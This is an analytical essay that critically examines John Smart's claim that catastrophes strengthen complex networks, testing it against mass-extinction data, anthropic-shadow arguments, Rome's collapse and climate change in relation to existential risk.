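# John Smart's claim that catastrophes strengthen complex systems, and his view of existential risk

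## Who John Smart is and what he claims about catastrophes

John M. Smart is an American futurist who studies accelerating change, by which he means the tendency of the most complex things in the universe to grow more complex ever faster. He thinks catastrophes help this process. An asteroid strike or the fall of an empire destroys a great deal, but in his view the larger web of life or civilisation keeps its essentials, innovates faster afterwards and withstands the next catastrophe better. He therefore expects technological civilisations to become safer, more self-regulating and more ethical as they advance. Many people who study the risk of human extinction expect roughly the opposite, that the danger will grow as technology advances.

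Smart came to the subject through the technological singularity, the idea that machines will surpass human intelligence and drive progress themselves. In 1999 he started SingularityWatch.com, which Edge's short biographical page, *John Smart*, describes as the first website to take a fully multidisciplinary look at accelerating change. In 2003 he founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a small nonprofit that ran three conferences at Stanford University over the next two years. In 2008 he and the philosopher Clément Vidal started Evo-Devo Universe, a research community that now has about 120 scholars on its mailing list. The foundation added a teaching arm, Foresight University, in 2015. Smart has written two books on foresight, the field's term for structured thinking about the future: *The Foresight Guide*, free online since 2016, and *Introduction to Foresight* (2021).

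His remarks on catastrophes are scattered through this work. He stated his view frankly in 2021, when he published an essay on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight and the search for alien life, and then debated it in the comments with Alex Tolley, a regular there.

### Evolution, development and the embryo

Smart divides change into two kinds, which he names after biological processes. Evolution, in his sense, is experimental and unpredictable, while development is convergent and predictable. An acorn grows into an oak, but nobody can predict where each branch will go. Identical twins also show both kinds of change, since their faces look alike but their fingerprints differ. As a rule of thumb, he attributes about 95% of change in a complex living system to evolution and 5% to development. He thinks the 5% matters just as much in the long run because it sets the limits within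 which everything else varies.

Evo-devo is a well-established field of biology that studies how the growth of embryos shapes and constrains evolution. Smart extends the terms "evolution" and "development" to societies, technologies, stars and the universe as a whole. In *Evo Devo Universe?*, Smart (2009) drops the hyphen to distinguish his own "speculative philosophy and systems theory" from what he calls the legitimate science.

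Smart holds that a catastrophe may destroy species, states or people, but that the network they belong to, all of life or all of civilisation, survives. "Well-built networks, not individuals or even groups, always progress," he writes. When Tolley asked what he meant by a network, Smart admitted that the question may be hard to answer well today. His starter answer was life itself, in which bacteria swap genes across species and viruses have supplied perhaps a tenth of the human genome. This vagueness matters, and so does the word "well-built". If any network that collapses is counted as badly built, no collapse could be evidence against the claim.

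Smart uses "immunity" to mean any capacity to detect, resist and repair damage, from antibodies to cybersecurity. "Antifragility" is the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb's word for getting stronger under stress rather than just withstanding it. Biologists call a related effect hormesis. The Acceleration Studies Foundation describes it as "capacity-building under stress" and credits it to the strength and diversity of the surrounding network. Muscles respond to exercise this way. But the same stress that strengthens an organism in small doses will kill it in large ones.

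Smart explains why complexity should bring safety by comparing an embryo with an adult. A grown organism fails far less often than a newly fertilised egg and behaves more predictably. According to Evo-Devo Universe, the rate of spontaneous abortion in humans falls from 40% in the first week of pregnancy to 0.1% in week 42, as "increasingly complex networks emerge and stabilize the fetus".

Tolley wasn't persuaded. He pointed out that embryos with serious genetic defects die early, which leaves the sound ones. Suppose 40 embryos in 100 carry a defect that kills in the first week and the other 60 carry none. The death rate drops from 40% to zero after that week, even though no embryo has become sturdier. Smart replied that weeding-out does occur, but that the body's tolerance for errors also grows. He said it wasn't clear to him which contributes more, though his intuition favours growing tolerance.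 The answer matters a lot for a civilisation, which has only itself, but hardly at all for a species with millions of embryos. If weeding-out explains most of the fall in deaths, a civilisation's long survival shows only that it has so far lacked the defects that would have killed it.

Smart also grants that the comparison extends to old age. Organisms grow too stable as they age, turn brittle and fail, and he thinks empires such as Rome do the same.

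A deeper difficulty is that a planetary civilisation, unlike an embryo, has no ancestors. An embryo develops reliably because countless earlier embryos with worse genes died, and the genes that remain have a long record of working. Smart has an answer, but it assumes a great deal. He suspects that the universe itself reproduces, as the physicist Lee Smolin has proposed it does through black holes, and that selection among universes has tuned the laws of physics so that intelligence develops dependably on Earth-like planets. Without that cosmology, the embryo analogy illustrates how safety might grow but gives little reason to think that it does.

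### The argument, step by step

Smart has not set his case out as a list. Put together from the 2021 essay and comments, it runs like this:

1. Complex networks store what matters redundantly. Many species carry the same body-building genes, and many places and people hold the same practical knowledge.
2. Shocks therefore destroy parts and spare the core. Mass extinctions are his main example: most species died, he argues, but very little of life's genetic diversity went with them.
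3. The survivors innovate faster than before.
4. Regulation grows with complexity. In an organism this means the circuits that correct errors. In a society Smart means ethics and empathy, which he believes hold large networks together and strengthen as those networks grow.
5. So advanced civilisations become safer and, on average, more ethical. Postbiological life, his term for intelligence that runs on machines instead of biochemistry, should be more so still.

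Steps 1 to 3 are historical claims that people can check against fossils and archives. Step 4 is harder to test. For its social half, Smart relies on Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and Rutger Bregman's *Humankind*, which argue that people have grown more constrained towards the good, for reasons Smart calls "yet-unclear". Tolley wondered whether violence in rich countries had simply become subtler, taking the form of imposed inequality.

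Even if Pinker is right, that is weak evidence that we are safe. Smart himself says that science and technology let people do evil "with ever-rising scale and intensity". He relies on well-built networks to police the few who would, so long as the majority behave decently. That works while one person or group can do only limited harm. Once a small group can do unlimited harm, a single failure of policing is enough for disaster, however ethical people are on average.

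The argument also runs together claims of quite different strength:

- *Networks recover.* Complexity returns after a shock, given time. A recovery that took ten million years would satisfy this.
- *Networks come back stronger.* Call this the catalysis claim: catastrophes speed up the growth of complexity and defences in the networks that survive them. Testing it means comparing the world after a disaster with the world that would have existed without one, which nobody gets to observe.
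- *No catastrophe is likely to end the process.* Smart calls the network's progress "very, very hard to stop, or slow down", and describes the road to machine life as a train "that we could not stop even if we wanted to".

In the comments, Smart moves from the survival of genetic diversity to antifragility within a few sentences, and he uses evidence of recovery to support a much stronger claim than it can justify. No number of recoveries shows that a catastrophe without recovery is unlikely, because if one had happened, nobody would be here to count it.

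### How the wording changed

In May 2003, Smart gave a talk to about thirty people in a Stanford dormitory. Chou (2003) wrote up the talk in *Understanding the Singularity*. One of the 37 slides, between slides on interdependence and incompleteness, was titled "System Meta-Properties: Immunity". Chou recorded only that slide's title. The title shows that Smart already thought of immunity as a general property of systems, but nothing in the notes ties it to catastrophe.

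In *Evo Devo Universe?* (2008), Smart makes the related claim that the more a system has evolved, the more tightly its own development constrains what it can do next. If he is right, systems become less free and more predictable as they evolve, but this makes them safer only if the path they settle into is a safe one.

By 2019 Smart had names for the catastrophe idea, which he traced back to the 2008 text. He called it "natural security" in general and the "catalytic catastrophe hypothesis" when he had a particular event in mind. He thought that catastrophes reduce variety, open up new room for exploration and set off bursts of innovation, and that the survivors gain immunity to further disruptions "of the same type".

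In Smart's account, catastrophes catalyse innovation. Immunity grows alongside it, but only against the kind of shock that has already struck. Real immune systems largely work this way too, as antibodies against measles don't protect against polio. Smart's formula therefore doesn't cover dangers without precedent.

In 2021 Smart made a broader claim. He called catastrophes "catalytic" to network complexity, said that well-built networks "get stronger and more innovative under stress", and no longer limited the claim to familiar shocks. The current statement by Evo-Devo Universe, which is unsigned and written on behalf of the community, is more careful. It credits the ecologist C. S. Holling, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and Taleb with the observation that catastrophes have a "hormetic effect" on networks, but adds the condition of "sufficient network redundancy and diversity".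 The same page also says that the stress must be "right-sized", a word Smart had applied to catastrophes in *The Foresight Guide* in 2018.

Limiting the claim to "right-sized" catastrophes makes it far more plausible, but also far less reassuring unless somebody can say beforehand which sizes are right. If a catastrophe's size is judged right only by whether the network came back stronger, then "right-sized catastrophes strengthen networks" is true by definition.

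### Transcension and existential risk

Smart's confidence that civilisations mature safely also supports his transcension hypothesis. The hypothesis addresses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations in such an old and large universe, by proposing that they turn inward. Smart argues that the leading edge of complexity has moved from galaxies to planets to brains to computer chips, each time into a smaller space with denser flows of energy and faster computation. He expects advanced civilisations to follow this path to its physical limit, something like a black hole, where they might meet all the others that have done the same. In the subtitle of his 2012 paper on the subject, he writes that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably" leave our universe.

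For transcension to happen "invariably", as Smart claims, development has to succeed nearly every time once a civilisation is well under way, much as a pregnancy in its ninth month nearly always ends in a birth. If most civilisations destroyed themselves young, that alone would explain why we see no sign of them, and transcension would be rare. The economist Robin Hanson calls the bleaker possibility the Great Filter, a step that almost nothing gets past on the way from dead matter to a civilisation spread across the stars.

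Evo-Devo Universe leaves open whether the "massively parallel nature of our universe" protects it against such filters. Perhaps it does, since a universe with billions of planets can lose most of them and still produce intelligence somewhere. Smart has allowed that a whole galaxy of stars may be needed to yield one intelligent planet. But protection for the universe as a whole does not mean that any particular planet is likely to survive.

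People who study existential risk ask about those odds. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Smart knows of the field, since he listed *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Bostrom co-edited, among his references in 2019. Smart does not use the term in the 2021 essay. In the comments, he comes closest to the subject when he separates problems of adaptation from problems of survival and calls climate change a problem of adaptation.

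The two sides can both be right because they are concerned with different outcomes. If humans died out while other life, or machines humans had built, kept growing more complex, Smart's network would have progressed and an existential catastrophe would also have occurred. His claim bears on existential risk only if the network's survival means that humanity survives too. The argument from redundancy gives no reason to expect that, because a redundant network can do without any one of its parts.

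Smart writes that "there is little science today to prove or disprove" his beliefs that networks grow better and that machine life is inevitable, but that they are still worth stating and arguing. He ends his summary of the 2008 paper, in the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books*, by asking whether its models are valid or "unsupportable speculation", and leaves the question to be settled later.

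Smart still thinks people should try to prevent bad futures. The foundation teaches people to think about four kinds of future: the probable, the possible, the preferred and the preventable. He calls imagining dystopias and asking how to prevent them "surely as important as positive visions". His example is Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which technological abundance comes with central control over what people may say, do or believe. He thinks such a future is improbable but plausible if enough decisions go wrong.

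This fits poorly with the unstoppable train. Smart responds by treating the destination as development and the route as evolution, so that people choose how they get there. Singularity Weblog's *John Smart* reproduces a passage in which he warns against "both overly free and overly determined models of the future". But if bad choices can only make the route worse, even the worst dystopia still leads to the destination, and if they can also prevent arrival, he has to give up his third and strongest claim.

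In practice he leans towards caution. The 2021 essay discusses a dispute between Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian astronomer who sent greetings to nearby stars without consulting many people first, and the writer David Brin, who wanted international debate before anyone sent more. Smart sided with Brin, even though he believes much the same as Zaitsev did, that any civilisation advanced enough to receive a message would also be kinder than we are.

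## Mass extinctions: does life come back stronger?

Smart's main historical evidence comes from fossils. Palaeontologists single out five mass extinctions in roughly the last 540 million years. Smart told Tolley that life's genetic diversity, above all the core genes that build bodies, survived them nearly intact, and that "immediately after each extinction" the survivors began to diversify faster.

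### What survives

No DNA remains from the great extinctions, so nobody can measure how much genetic diversity they destroyed. Biologists use the tree of life as a stand-in. The length of a branch is the time a lineage evolved separately, and the total length of the branches measures the evolutionary history of a set of species. Sean Nee and Robert May calculated in *Extinction and the Loss of Evolutionary History* (1997) that about 80% of this history can survive the loss of about 95% of species.

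That is possible because most species have close relatives, and a branch disappears only when every species on it dies. Suppose the number of species has long been steady and the survivors are a random draw. If k out of n species survive, the share of history that remains is roughly

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

If 150,000 of three million species survive, 81% of the evolutionary tree remains. If 50 of 1,000 species survive, only 60% remains, so a big tree withstands the same proportional loss of species better than a small one.

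This is good evidence for Smart's claim about diversity if species die at random. Purvis, Agapow and colleagues found in *Nonrandom Extinction and the Loss of Evolutionary History* (2000) that today's threatened species cluster on particular branches of the evolutionary tree. They counted 120 more bird and mammal genera at risk than random extinction would endanger. The extra loss of mammals' evolutionary history alone would equal the loss of a phylum, one of the broadest groups of animals, with a single species. Biologists still dispute how much difference the clustering makes.

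Whole branches also died in the end-Permian extinction, the worst of the five, 252 million years ago. *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery* (Nicholls, Wignall and colleagues, 2026) reports that it finished off the trilobites, the sea scorpions and two major groups of corals. Evolutionary history takes a long time to replace, even after much smaller losses. Mongabay's *As the mammal tree of life suffers hits* (2018) reports that more than 300 mammal species have died out since shortly before the last ice age, taking with them 2.5 billion years of evolutionary history, summed over all their branches. Evolution would need at least three million years to replace it, even if people stopped climate change and further extinctions within 50 years.

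Smart's argument is safest for the core genes because so many animals share them, but that also makes them weak evidence. Flies and mice build their bodies with many of the same genes, so almost any surviving animal carries much of the set. An extinction could kill every vertebrate and leave most of those genes intact.

Ecological roles survived well too. Nicholls and colleagues report that very few broad ways of life, such as burrowing or swimming after prey, vanished from the oceans in the end-Permian extinction. But far fewer species were left in each role, which palaeontologists call a "skeleton crew". Smart says redundancy keeps networks safe, and this extinction removed much of it. Tolley had warned that the safety of an ecological web depends on its structure, since losing one important predator or pollinator can damage everything around it. With a skeleton crew, more roles depend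 on a handful of species.

### How long recovery takes

The end-Permian extinction killed 81–94% of marine animal species. Huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia heated the oceans, starved them of oxygen and made them more acidic. How long life took to recover depends on what one counts:

- *One million years.* By then a varied community of fish, molluscs and arthropods lived at Guiyang in China. *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, an interview with the palaeontologists Douglas H. Erwin and Shuzhong Shen, cites this find as evidence that recovery was much faster than researchers believed two decades ago.
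- *About five million years.* The global number of genera returned to its earlier level, at the earliest estimate.
- *Eight to ten million years.* Reefs had recovered and large predators again hunted on the continental shelves.
- *Around 50 million years.* *A multiscale view of the Phanerozoic fossil record*, which groups fossils into networks, places full recovery of the global biosphere in the Early Jurassic.

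The end-Cretaceous extinction, which killed all dinosaurs except birds 66 million years ago, was less severe. It killed about three quarters of species, by the usual estimate. In Patagonia, individual offshore communities of molluscs regained their diversity within about 500,000 years, according to *Rebuilding Biodiversity of Patagonian Marine Molluscs after the End-Cretaceous Mass Extinction*. But the region's total diversity stayed below its old level throughout the roughly four-million-year geological stage that followed the extinction. Surviving species persisted and kept new ones out, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophe clears the way for innovation.

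Palaeontologists disagree about why the end-Permian recovery took so long. Many blame continuing heat and lack of oxygen. *The main stage of recovery after the end-Permian mass extinction* also discusses the possibility that the extinction was too big for a quick recovery. New species may arise faster where many species already compete and interact, so diversification would slow once diversity fell below some threshold. If so, a large enough catastrophe has the opposite effect to the one the catalysis claim predicts.

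The same period provides a test of Smart's 2019 version of the claim, in which survivors gain protection against further shocks of the same type. Within about three million years of the main extinction, tropical seas heated up again, to more than 38 °C at the surface, and oxygen ran short. Ammonoids (shelled relatives of squid) and conodonts (small eel-like animals) had recovered quickly, but they suffered heavy losses again and showed no visible protection against heat.

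Smart could answer that immunity builds up in the whole network over much longer spans. Some older studies support him, since they found that the proportion of taxonomic families dying out has fallen over the last 500 million years. More recent work on species, described in the next part, found no significant decline. Both results can be right, because a family survives if any one of its species does. As families gain species, they can become less likely to die out even if species go extinct at the same rate as before.

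The evidence that life comes back different is much better than the evidence that it comes back stronger. By the Middle Triassic, the seas held reptiles unlike anything in the Permian, and communities with more mobile or burrowing animals. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that "restructuring" may describe this better than "recovery", and some researchers think the extinction gave rise to modern marine ecosystems. A supporter of Smart could fairly call these changes innovation.

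### Do great extinctions set off great radiations?

Biologists call a burst of new species a radiation. Hoyal Cuthill, Guttenberg and Budd (2020), in *Impacts of speciation and extinction measured by an evolutionary decay clock*, tested whether major radiations follow mass extinctions. They took 1,273,254 fossil finds of 171,231 species from a public database and used machine learning to place each species in a 16-dimensional space. The program started with random positions and repeatedly compared pairs of species, moving them closer if they had lived at the same time and further apart if they had not, until distance predicted the probability that two species had coexisted. Sudden gaps in the resulting map mark times when one set of species gave way to another.

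The team's simpler count is the one relevant to Smart's claim. For each one-million-year step, they calculated the shares of species that appeared and vanished. Among the most disruptive 5% of steps, they found twelve mass extinctions, fifteen mass radiations and two events that were both. They then looked for the event that came closest to reversing each one's shares of new and lost species. The greatest radiation, the Cambrian explosion, had 87% new species and 12% losses. Its closest reverse, the end-Permian extinction, had 19% new species and 73% losses, but came 289 million years later.

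In general, mass extinctions did not lead into radiations of similar size. The correlation was 0.20, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 30% of the time. The dates of the five great extinctions show how irregular the pattern is:

| Extinction | Millions of years ago | Species lost in that step | Wait until the next mass radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 443 | 59% | 85 million years |
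| Late Devonian | 372 | 42% | 14 million years |
| End-Permian | 252 | 73% | 1 million years |
| End-Triassic | 201 | 47% | 35 million years |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | 55% | 10 million years |

The end-Triassic wait is a close call, because 40% of species in that step were new and the cut-off was about 42%. The end-Permian extinction, the largest catastrophe of all, is the clear exception. It fits Smart's claim best, because two mass radiations followed it within five million years. However, percentages overstate a recovery from a low base. If 100 species fall to 20 and 20 new ones appear, half of all species are new but the total is still only 40.

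Hoyal Cuthill and colleagues argue that the largest radiations happened when life found new places and ways to live, as when plants and animals spread across the land at the start of the Carboniferous. They did not correct the database for uncertain dates or uneven preservation, so any single wait in the table is less reliable than the overall pattern. Their result is consistent with a weaker claim, that extinctions often make smaller radiations possible, as with the rise of mammals after the dinosaurs. But Smart said that diversification sped up after *each* extinction, and the fossil record doesn't support that.

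Computer simulations give him more support. In *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution* (2015), Joel Lehman and Risto Miikkulainen repeatedly wiped out the organisms in most niches of two simulated worlds. Lineages that could spread quickly into empty niches were more likely to survive several such events, so the ability to evolve increased. This is a real mechanism for catalysis, but it needs a long series of catastrophes that each leave survivors. In the simulations in *Simulating macroevolutionary trends and open-ended evolution with a novel mechanistic multi-level approach* (2025), the rates of extinction and of new species forming usually rose and fell together, but recovery was often delayed until new species began to appear at the normal rate again.

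Smart concedes that the rate at which new families appear "has been saturating since the Cambrian". He thinks life's genetic code accumulates constraints with age, because every new feature must work with the old ones. If he is right, the five great mass extinctions have not kept biological innovation accelerating, and any bursts they caused were temporary. He expects machines to escape this limit by rewriting their own code.

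### Tolley's objection about survivors

Tolley suspected that Smart was mistaking survivorship bias for growing stability. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by its survivors. After their disagreement about embryos, Tolley gave the example of wartime researchers deciding where to put armour on aircraft. The planes that came home had holes where a plane can be hit and still fly, so the armour belonged where those planes had no holes. He thought adults look sturdy for a similar reason, because the people with fatal defects have already died.

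Smart replied that they might be talking about different things. He meant the survival curve, which shows the odds of surviving from a given age onwards. For a growing organism, those odds improve until maturity. He called this a known feature of development, whereas survivorship bias is a mistake in how people perceive the past.

Smart is right that the curve is real, but Tolley was trying to explain it, and the curve looks the same whether individuals grow tougher or the weak ones die first. Demographers can draw the curve for embryos only because they count the ones that die. Nobody has counted dead biospheres, and the only living planet we know of is the one we live on. Smart's reply partly answers the objection for embryos, whose tolerance for errors may well grow, but it fails for life on Earth.

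Similar biases affect the fossil record. Budd and Mann (2020), in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, argue that some features of great diversifications may be purely statistical. A young group with few species can easily die out by bad luck, so the groups that last long enough to be studied tend to be those that multiplied quickly at the start. An early burst may therefore need no special cause. Budd and Mann (2025) reproduced very uneven patterns of evolution in a model with no mechanism specific to one period or group. Tolley had similarly said that researchers should always test their explanations against randomness. Smart correctly answered that random models are so flexible that they can seem to explain events with known causes.

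### The anthropic shadow

Observer selection is a stronger form of survivorship bias, in which only survivors can examine the record. Imagine 1,000 planets with life, each with a 50% chance of being sterilised in each of three eras. About 500 survive the first era, 250 the second and 125 the third. If observers then evolve on those 125 planets, they will all see a perfect record of survival. But their planets will be no safer than before, so each will still have a 50% chance of being sterilised in the next era.

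Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, use this idea to argue that people underestimate natural risks. The "shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that we could never discover because we would not exist if they had happened. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among histories that still contain humans, the share with a catastrophe is

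PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

The paper gives the example of an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 0.5 chance of happening (P) and that people have a 0.1 chance of surviving (Q). Out of 1,000 histories, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive in 50 of those. So only 50 of the 550 histories with survivors, or 1 in 11, contain an eruption. Survivors who estimate the chance from these histories will get 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 2, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. The problem shrinks when evidence comes from beyond Earth, such as astronomers' direct counts of dangerous asteroids.

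The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this bias essentially vanishes once one counts all the evidence, because long survival is a reason to think the risk is low. If we add 1,000 safer planets to the example, each with a 1% chance of sterilisation per era, about 970 of them survive, compared with 125 of the dangerous ones. Observers who don't know which kind of planet they live on should bet almost eight to one that it is a safer one.

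Thomas illustrates the point with the Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns nothing from their long lives, but one who picks ten young people on it at random and sees them all reach 100 learns a great deal. To show that Earth's record can be informative in the same way, Thomas imagines a Martian who would have been alive to watch if life on Earth had ended. She sees that life has survived and concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same evidence, apart from knowing that they are not the Martian, so they should conclude the same.

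He says the factor of 5.5 applies when we already know the chance of an eruption. If we knew it was 1 in 2, we should expect to find fewer eruptions in our past than that chance implies. But when we estimate the chance from the record, our survival is also evidence that the chance is low, and the two effects cancel. His argument depends on treating chances in the ordinary way even when they determine how many observers exist, and he expects other philosophers to dispute that step.

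In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts the anthropic shadow and infers that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, and that surprisingly small human actions could therefore trigger it. If Thomas is right, the shadow doesn't support this inference.

Thomas's argument is persuasive for natural hazards that strike at a steady rate, but it gives Smart only limited support, because a danger that was always low would explain a long record of survival as well as growing immunity would. Both sides also doubt that people can learn much from the distant past about new kinds of danger, such as those humans create.

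### Networks and species

Thomas also reworks an estimate of natural risk to our own species. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. This is reassuring about natural hazards, and it concerns the right unit, our species, whereas Smart's evidence about genes and ecosystems concerns a much larger one.

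Species die out and others replace them even without a great catastrophe. Hoyal Cuthill and colleagues found that the share of species common to two dates falls to half, on average, when the dates are 4.4 million years apart, and to a tenth when they are 18.6 million years apart. Abundance does not guarantee a species' survival. The most abundant molluscs in Patagonia died out at the end of the Cretaceous, and most of the molluscs that replaced them came from those that survived.

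Ćirković and colleagues define existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which is slightly broader than a threat to humans. Under that definition, intelligent successors might count as survival, but plants and insects alone would not. In the extinction that Nee and May considered, 80% of evolutionary history survives, but the average species has a 5% chance of surviving. Humans might have better odds than average because they are numerous and live almost everywhere, but the survival of other lineages would not improve those odds.

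## The fall of Rome, climate change and disasters that allow no second try

Tolley objected that after the fall of Rome, Western civilisation needed more than a millennium to become as great again, which he called "rather a long timescale for that arc of progress to recover". Smart replied that he had once thought the same, but that a closer look convinced him the network had hardly fallen. He thought only "the particular set of organizations and priorities that was Rome" had failed.

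### What failed and what continued

Smart thinks history alternates between "developmental" periods, when order is imposed from above, and "evolutionary" periods, when people experiment from below. Rome was developmental. Its engineering and organisation advanced enormously, but it became overdeveloped and brittle and "had to fail and reorganize". The Christian order that followed cared less for cities and commerce and was just as hostile to individual experiment. Even so, Smart says, practical technology kept improving on a more local scale. Benedictine monks spread useful techniques, water wheels multiplied across Europe, and the centre of science moved to the Middle East. He credits this to the way good networks store knowledge in many places and shift their centres after a local catastrophe.

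Tolley thought the network had plainly shrunk. Rome could no longer hold its frontier, travel became less reliable, trade became harder and life got worse for many people in England. He called this "a breaking of established networks, not increasing them". Smart was judging the network by its knowledge and Tolley by its connections, so they were partly talking about different things.

Recent scholarship partly supports each of them. In *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse, Kemp (2025) reports that the city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000. But the eastern half of the empire lasted roughly another thousand years, and Germanic rulers kept much of Roman culture in the west. A woman born in Britain in 360 might have grown up in a prosperous market town and been living in a country without large towns or currency by the time she was sixty, while an aristocrat in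 southern France might have noticed little more than a change of tax collector.

Kemp's figures also fit the idea that great empires are brittle. States have lasted 326 years on average, but those covering more than a million square kilometres have lasted only 155. However, these figures link fragility to size, whereas Smart's theory links it to age.

The collapse may have helped many of the people Rome ruled. Kemp estimates that the empire enslaved 100–200 million people in all, and in the interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’* he says that after its fall "people actually got taller and healthier". Height is a narrow measure of a good life, and being freed from an oppressive state is not the same as being better protected against the next disaster. Still, Smart is right that the end of an empire need not be a catastrophe for everyone in it.

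Other collapses left much less behind than Rome's. Cahokia, a city of 10,000–15,000 people near the Mississippi, flourished around 1050–1100 and then emptied, along with the country for hundreds of kilometres to its south-east. Much of the wider culture survived, but Kemp reports that the region's Native Americans have no stories about the city, and nobody revived its experiment with urban life. Rome had dozens of imitators and is the best-known collapse, partly because so much of it survived, which makes it a favourable example for Smart's claim.

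### What the lead shows

Smart and Tolley argued about Rome without numbers, but Greenland's ice provides some. The Romans got much of their silver from ores that also contain lead. Smelting these ores released lead into the air, and a little of it fell with the snow on Greenland. McConnell, Wilson and colleagues measured this lead in an ice core dated to within a year or two, then used a model of winds to estimate Europe's lead emissions (*Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, 2018).

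Emissions at the height of the empire were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, struck in 165, and stayed low for more than 500 years. The western empire lasted about three more centuries after the plague struck. This fits poorly with Smart's comparison with old age, because the disease struck the empire near its economic peak. He could answer that brittleness means failing to recover from a blow.

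When Europe recovered depends on whether a temporary recovery counts. McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2019), in *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production*, found in 13 Arctic ice cores that lead pollution first rose above its imperial level in the eighth century and stayed there for 45 years. It dropped sharply after Charlemagne died in 814. Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026), in *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, report that the medieval rise peaked around 1200, at about the early Roman level. Tolley's millennium is roughly right on this measure.

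But Delile and colleagues also found continuity of the kind Smart describes. They matched lead from 19 European peat bogs to known ores and found that mining declined after Rome fell but stayed in largely the same regions. The Rhineland, Britain and the southern Massif Central in France remained important sources, and the researchers think rivers such as the Rhône and Saône continued to carry the metal.

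Some places did better still. *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England* (2025) studied a sediment core from a Roman metalworking town in Yorkshire. Archaeology's *Britain's Economy Remained Surprisingly Robust After Roman Collapse* reports that smelting there increased until the mid-sixth century, although Roman rule had ended around 400, and then declined around 550–600, perhaps because of another plague.

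Lead in the ice is an imperfect measure of the Roman economy and its technology. From the late third century the Roman state relied mainly on gold and copper coins, so it needed less silver, and water wheels leave no lead in the ice. The lead record therefore can't refute Smart's claim that practical technology kept improving, but it does show that a large, complex industry can shrink for centuries while the knowledge behind it survives.

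The Black Death fits Smart's claim better. It killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, and lead pollution fell by half or more. In northern Greenland's ice, lead pollution then stayed mostly low for about a century, compared with more than five centuries after the Antonine plague. Medieval Europe may have been more resilient than Rome, but two plagues are a small sample, and none of this evidence links the quicker recovery to lessons from the earlier disaster.

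For the catalysis claim to hold, Rome's fall must also have sped up later progress. The best argument for this is that a divided Europe let rival states experiment, but we can't compare it with a Europe in which Rome survived. Smart also says that the network is always accelerating "at its leading edge" and almost always progressing somewhere. If the leading edge is wherever things are going best, even a long decline across a whole continent can't count against him.

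### When there is nowhere else

Smart's explanation of how knowledge survived depends on the catastrophe being local. Science could move to the Middle East because that region had not collapsed with Rome. Kemp argues that today's societies form one interconnected system, so a collapse would be global. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, and more than half of all people live in cities, which past collapses hit hardest. Tolley had made a similar point about supply chains, where one break can set off others.

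Smart reasonably answers that people now keep far more copies of their knowledge than the Romans did. Only an extraordinarily destructive catastrophe would eliminate every medical textbook. But extra copies protect knowledge better than they protect the ability to use it, because turning a textbook into a vaccine also requires trained people, electricity and working factories.

### Climate change

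Tolley worried that climate change might degrade civilisation or even bring it down. Smart called it "a major problem of human adaptation" but did not think it threatened human survival. He suggested that Tolley was giving in to political fashion by mentioning collapse.

Some of his reasons were stronger than others. He pointed to exponential progress in cutting carbon and to people choosing less material ways of living. Clean energy was growing fast in 2021, but global carbon emissions were still around their record high. He also said that population was "collapsing globally". Birth rates were falling, but the world's population was still growing.

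Smart recommended *Why Climate Change is Good for the World*, a 2013 Spectator article by the British writer Matt Ridley. He called it the best short piece on the subject he had ever read and said he reread it at least once a year. Tolley advised him to avoid Ridley, whom he considered as unreliable as Bjørn Lomborg, who wrote *The Skeptical Environmentalist*. Tolley didn't identify an error in the article, so his warning doesn't rebut it. A more basic difficulty is that even if warming did more good than harm in the most likely case, we would still know little about the worst cases, on which human survival depends.

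Researchers know too little about the worst cases to be confident either way. Kemp and ten co-authors argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists had dangerously neglected whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or extinction. In his book, Kemp writes that the planet is now warming about ten times faster than it did before the end-Permian extinction. Faster warming gives species and societies less time to adapt. But the total warming also matters, and the end-Permian warming went on for much longer, so the comparison is a reason for concern but doesn't predict a similar death toll.

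Smart may well be right that climate change alone won't kill everyone. But his choice between adaptation and survival leaves out the outcome that worried Tolley, in which people survive but civilisation doesn't recover. A permanent loss of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe too. Climate change could also contribute to one indirectly, for example if food shortages helped to start a nuclear war.

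Smart still wanted people to "greatly decarbonize" and said it would be "reckless" to assume that change would happen without them. He thought people need ever more alarming stories to make them act, although he believed those stories never describe the most probable future, which is "that we always adapt". But if people adapt because they are alarmed, convincing them that they always adapt could make them less likely to do so.

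### Learning requires survivors

Bostrom made the central objection to this way of thinking in *Existential Risks* (2002). People usually deal with danger by trial and error, working out what went wrong in one disaster and taking precautions against the next. This can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Bostrom wrote that even the worst disasters in history were only ripples on "the great sea of life". In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) ask how people who have known only ripples could understand or stop a tidal wave.

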